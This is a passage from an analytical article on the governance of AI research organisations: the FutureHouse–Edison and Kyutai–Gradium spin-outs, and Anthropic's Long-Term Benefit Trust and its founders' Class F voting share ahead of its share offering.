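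### Who could negotiate for FutureHouse?

Rodriques and White said they would run both organisations "for the time being", with "strict controls" against self-dealing and private benefit. They did not describe the controls, so outsiders cannot tell whether the founders took part in FutureHouse's decision on the terms, or whether anyone else negotiated for FutureHouse.

Tony Kulesa may also have had a conflict of interest. Edison Scientific lists him as its executive director, a partner at the investment firm Pillar VC and a founding member of FutureHouse's board. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Pillar invested in Edison's first funding round. Edison's page describes his board membership in the past tense, so he may have left before the spin-out. If he was still a director, he could not have counted as disinterested, and FutureHouse would have needed other directors to approve the deal. Schmidt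 is not among the round's named investors, but the round also included an unnamed biotech investor and some unnamed individuals.

That round is also the best available evidence of what Edison was worth. Edison announced $70 million on 18 December 2025, six weeks after the spin-out. If, hypothetically, the money bought 20% of the company, Edison would have been worth $280 million before the investment, and a tenth of its shares would have been worth $28 million. Some of this value came from the founders and staff, whom a charity doesn't own. But an appraiser in November 2025 would have had a much easier job than OpenAI's in 2019, because investors were about to set a price and drug companies were already asking to buy the product.

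Two tax questions remain open. If FutureHouse claims its tax exemption as a scientific organisation, an exclusive licence would have to be the only practicable way to get the technology to the public. That is hard to argue because executives at six large drug companies had shown interest, although they wanted a finished service and not necessarily the code. FutureHouse may also be a private foundation, since most of its money comes from one donor. If so, the stricter self-dealing rules could apply to its deal with Edison.

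### Kyutai and Gradium

Kyutai is a nonprofit lab in Paris that works mostly on speech. It started in 2023 with €300 million in backing from Schmidt, the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel and the shipping magnate Rodolphe Saadé. Its models include Moshi, which holds a spoken conversation without first converting speech to text. Kyutai released its models openly and allowed commercial use, according to Sifted's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt backs voice AI startup Gradium* (2025).

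In September 2025 three Kyutai scientists, Neil Zeghidour, Laurent Mazaré and Alexandre Défossez, founded the voice company Gradium with Olivier Teboul, a former Google engineer. Zeghidour, who had also co-founded Kyutai, told Sifted that forming a company was "not at all the plan to start with". Businesses had adopted Kyutai's models but could not improve them to the quality they needed, so he saw an opening for a company to do that work.

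Gradium did not need a special licence for the models Kyutai had already released, because it could use them on the same terms as anyone else, including its larger competitor ElevenLabs. This is an advantage of open release when founders leave to start a company, since they cannot take exclusive rights to models that are already available to everyone.

Zeghidour said Gradium would have access to Kyutai's ongoing research and would create commercial value for the lab in return. Gradium (2025) told customers that its team's "natural proximity" to Kyutai's researchers gives it a "fast, direct path" from research to products. Neither organisation has explained whether Gradium sees results before the public does, whether it can ask Kyutai to delay a release, or who owns work that their staff produce together.

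The timing of publication could matter a great deal. Suppose Kyutai finishes a new speech model in January and publishes it in June. If Gradium gets the model in January, it in effect has an exclusive licence for five months, even though the model later becomes free for everyone. Zeghidour spoke of a "very strong speed constraint" in competing with bigger companies. If Kyutai instead publishes as soon as the model works, Gradium's only advantage is that its founders understand the research unusually well, which no licence could change.

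Niel, Saadé and Schmidt, whom Aruco identifies as Kyutai's patrons, all invested in Gradium's first round of $70 million. As donors they might want Kyutai to publish quickly, but a delay would benefit them as shareholders. They gave €300 million to a lab that released its work for free, so profit is unlikely to have been their main motive in 2023. It is still awkward that the people best able to pressure Kyutai now own part of its closest commercial partner. Kyutai has not announced who elects its board or who approved its arrangement with Gradium.

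Kyutai also owns shares in Gradium, but the size of its stake and what it gave in exchange are undisclosed. Zeghidour argued that the company would help "sustain non-profit research", because training AI costs more than a nonprofit can easily raise. How much it can help depends on the size of the stake. If Kyutai owned 10% and Gradium were worth $1 billion, the stake would be worth $100 million, less than a third of what the donors provided at the start, and Kyutai could get money from it only by selling shares or collecting dividends. In July 2026 Gradium extended its first round to more than $100 million, with the chip maker NVIDIA among the new investors, according to Goodwin (2026), the law firm that advised Gradium. Kyutai probably owns a smaller fraction now, because it would have had to buy some of the new shares to avoid dilution.

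| | FutureHouse and Edison | Kyutai and Gradium |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's main funders | Schmidt | Niel, Saadé and Schmidt |
| Which of them own shares in the company | None named | All three |
| Existing technology | Platform moved to Edison | Released models open to anyone |
| New research | Undisclosed | Gradium has access, on undisclosed terms |
| What the nonprofit received | Undisclosed | Shares, number undisclosed |
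| Who approved the deal | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

On this evidence, Kyutai's arrangement looks better for the public. Kyutai still releases models, including a recent one that transcribes music. It calls Gradium its "first spin-off", so it may repeat the arrangement. FutureHouse may have obtained equally good terms, but it hasn't given outsiders a way to check.

### Anthropic's trust

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. It has shareholders and owns its models outright. No charity ever owned Claude, so there is no question of whether a charity received fair value for it. Charity law also gives attorneys general no role in overseeing the company. Whether Anthropic pursues its public purpose depends on its directors, and therefore on who elects them.

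Anthropic has had a Long-Term Benefit Trust since 2023. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for a public share sale, the trust is meant to be an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees" with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. It holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. OpenAI's Class N shares give its Foundation a similar power, but the Foundation also owns a large part of the company. The Class T share carries no right to profits, so the trustees gain nothing from it if Anthropic rushes out a product. Like the members of OpenAI's nonprofit board, the trustees choose their own successors.

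OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 was an early test of confidence in Anthropic's structure. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's investors and clients spent that weekend asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and that he told them it could not.

Anthropic's trust took a long time to get its board majority. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston asked whether the trust really elects most of the board and answered "Kinda". In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had joined the board and that trust-appointed directors were now a majority. By October they had lost that majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the structure before the share sale, lists four trust seats out of seven, but one of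 the four was vacant. That left three trust directors (Narasimhan, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell) and three others: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The chief executive breaks ties, so Dario Amodei would have won if the board had split along those lines.

### Seven founders and one share

The prospectus introduced a second special share, a single Class F share that Anthropic is to issue to Founder LLC just before the public offering closes. Founder LLC's members are the seven founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose, but no right to profits. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra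 voting power before.

Public investors will buy Class A shares, which have one vote each. The company's strategic business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote. These are unrelated to OpenAI's Class N shares. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which vote only on certain matters.

The founders also own Class A shares, whose votes add to the 50.1%. Financial Express counts between 241 million and 245 million of these shares for each founder, including some stock options and shares that Dario Amodei votes for other people. If the founders held a tenth of the Class A votes, for example, they would have about 55% of all votes.

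Selling more shares does not dilute the Class F share, so Anthropic's founders can raise as much money as they like and keep their majority. The stake proposed for Musk in 2017 was not protected from dilution.

A majority of the founders must agree, though. Each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so four of the seven can decide how it votes. If two founders left, three of the remaining five could. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, explains that if no majority agrees, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A shareholders' votes. This is a sensible protection against one person taking over, and it partly provides what Brockman and Sutskever wanted from Musk. But it doesn't protect against the founders acting as a group, and they have worked together for years and include two siblings.

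### Who wins a disagreement

The trust and the founders can each fill three board seats without the other's agreement. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust also nominates the seventh director, but that nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders will probably control that committee, and Daniela Amodei is on it.

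Stock exchange rules would usually keep an executive off such a committee, but Nasdaq exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company". Anthropic has this status because the trust elects most of the board, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story in The Standard. The trust's majority therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that can veto the trust's choice for the deciding seat.

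If the trust nominates a safety researcher for the seventh seat and the committee refuses, the seat stays empty and the board has three directors from each side. If the chief executive's tie-breaking vote still applies after the share offering, the founders win every evenly split vote and have little reason to compromise on a candidate. Otherwise, a tied board cannot act, which favours whoever prefers the status quo. Once someone fills the seat, neither the trust nor the founders can remove that director alone.

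| Dispute | Who prevails |
|---|---|
| One of the trust's three seats | The trust |
| One of the three seats that shareholders elect | The founders |
| The seventh seat | Neither alone; a vacancy probably favours the founders |
| A merger the founders oppose | The founders, in the shareholder vote |
| A merger the trust's directors oppose | The trust's side, if four directors vote no |
| A cut in the trust's powers | The trust, unless employees side with the founders |

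A merger normally needs the board's approval and then a majority of shareholders' votes. The founders can defeat any merger in the shareholder vote. The Class T share does not count on general shareholder matters, so the trust has to rely on its directors to stop a merger at the board. Three of them can do so only if the seventh director joins them, or if the board ties and the chief executive cannot cast a deciding vote. The trust cannot order its directors to vote no. It can only replace them, and it can replace only three of them freely.

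Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If an ordinary majority of the seven directors is enough to dismiss him, the trust's three directors would need one more vote. That is a lower barrier than OpenAI's two-thirds rule, but the fourth vote would have to come from a director the founders' side had accepted or elected.

Management makes licensing and product decisions under the board's supervision, and according to the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. If Anthropic wanted to give one customer exclusive use of a model, the trustees could only advise against it or replace the directors they control.

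### Changing the trust itself

The rules for weakening the trust are the hardest part of the structure to determine. Under the certificate of incorporation that applied in early October, converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. But according to a Harvard law paper reported by Fortune (2026) in June, a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. The writer loops found no such power in the certificate and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

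Some critics had worried that an activist investor might buy enough shares to abolish the trust, install managers who cared only about profit, and then resell the shares at a higher price. The Class F share makes that much harder if ending the trust now requires the founders' support.

The founders may have gained the power that the activist has lost. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the founders need the employees' votes. Anthropic's staff may be hard to persuade, since many presumably joined because of its stated concern for safety. But they also work for the founders and usually hold shares whose value depends on the company's growth. They could vote with the founders against the trust, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave to get their way in 2023.

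### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' doubts

Anthropic defends the structure on the grounds that safety can be expensive. It warns investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities to serve its public benefit purpose. Without the structure, shareholders who disliked this could vote out the directors responsible. Anthropic also calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which should weaken any personal interest in the share price, though they would still be very rich.

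The argument is a reason to keep outside shareholders from controlling Anthropic. It is a weaker reason to give the founders half the votes, since the trust was already supposed to protect the mission. One answer is that the trust has no authority over mergers or shareholder proposals, so without the Class F share a large investor could win those votes. But Anthropic could have given that blocking power to the trust instead of to the founders, whom the trust is meant to supervise.

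The prospectus warns investors that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders, and that the structure could obstruct a merger or the removal of directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) argues that public shareholders will have "zero voice" and must have faith that seven people will always do the right thing. That is correct on any matter the founders agree about, but slightly too strong as a general claim, because Class A votes would decide a matter on which the founders were deadlocked.

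Other critics are more doubtful about the trust than about the founders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks it can hold Anthropic to account on AI safety only up to a point. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the same outlet, HeadTopics, that the real test will come when public benefit gets costly. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The directors it has chosen lend his view some support, since they include a drug company's chief executive, a co-founder of Netflix and a former White House official. Narasimhan and Liddell, the current members of the board's safety and risk committee, have run large organisations, but neither is known for technical work on AI.

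Anthropic's finances could also limit both the trust and the founders. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it by Mowshowitz's count, so it depends much less on its next investor than OpenAI did in 2019 or 2024. But it has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. A director who wanted to stop selling a model for six months would have to consider how Anthropic would pay those bills.

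The founders' formal power ends if enough of them leave. The Class F share then disappears, and the trust, which would still elect most of the board, becomes the most powerful party in the company. The founders therefore have a reason not to copy Altman's supporters by walking out. Once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so a hostile shareholder could not replace all of the elected directors in one year. Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share passing to someone who does not care about its mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but the new holder would choose most of the people who interpret them.
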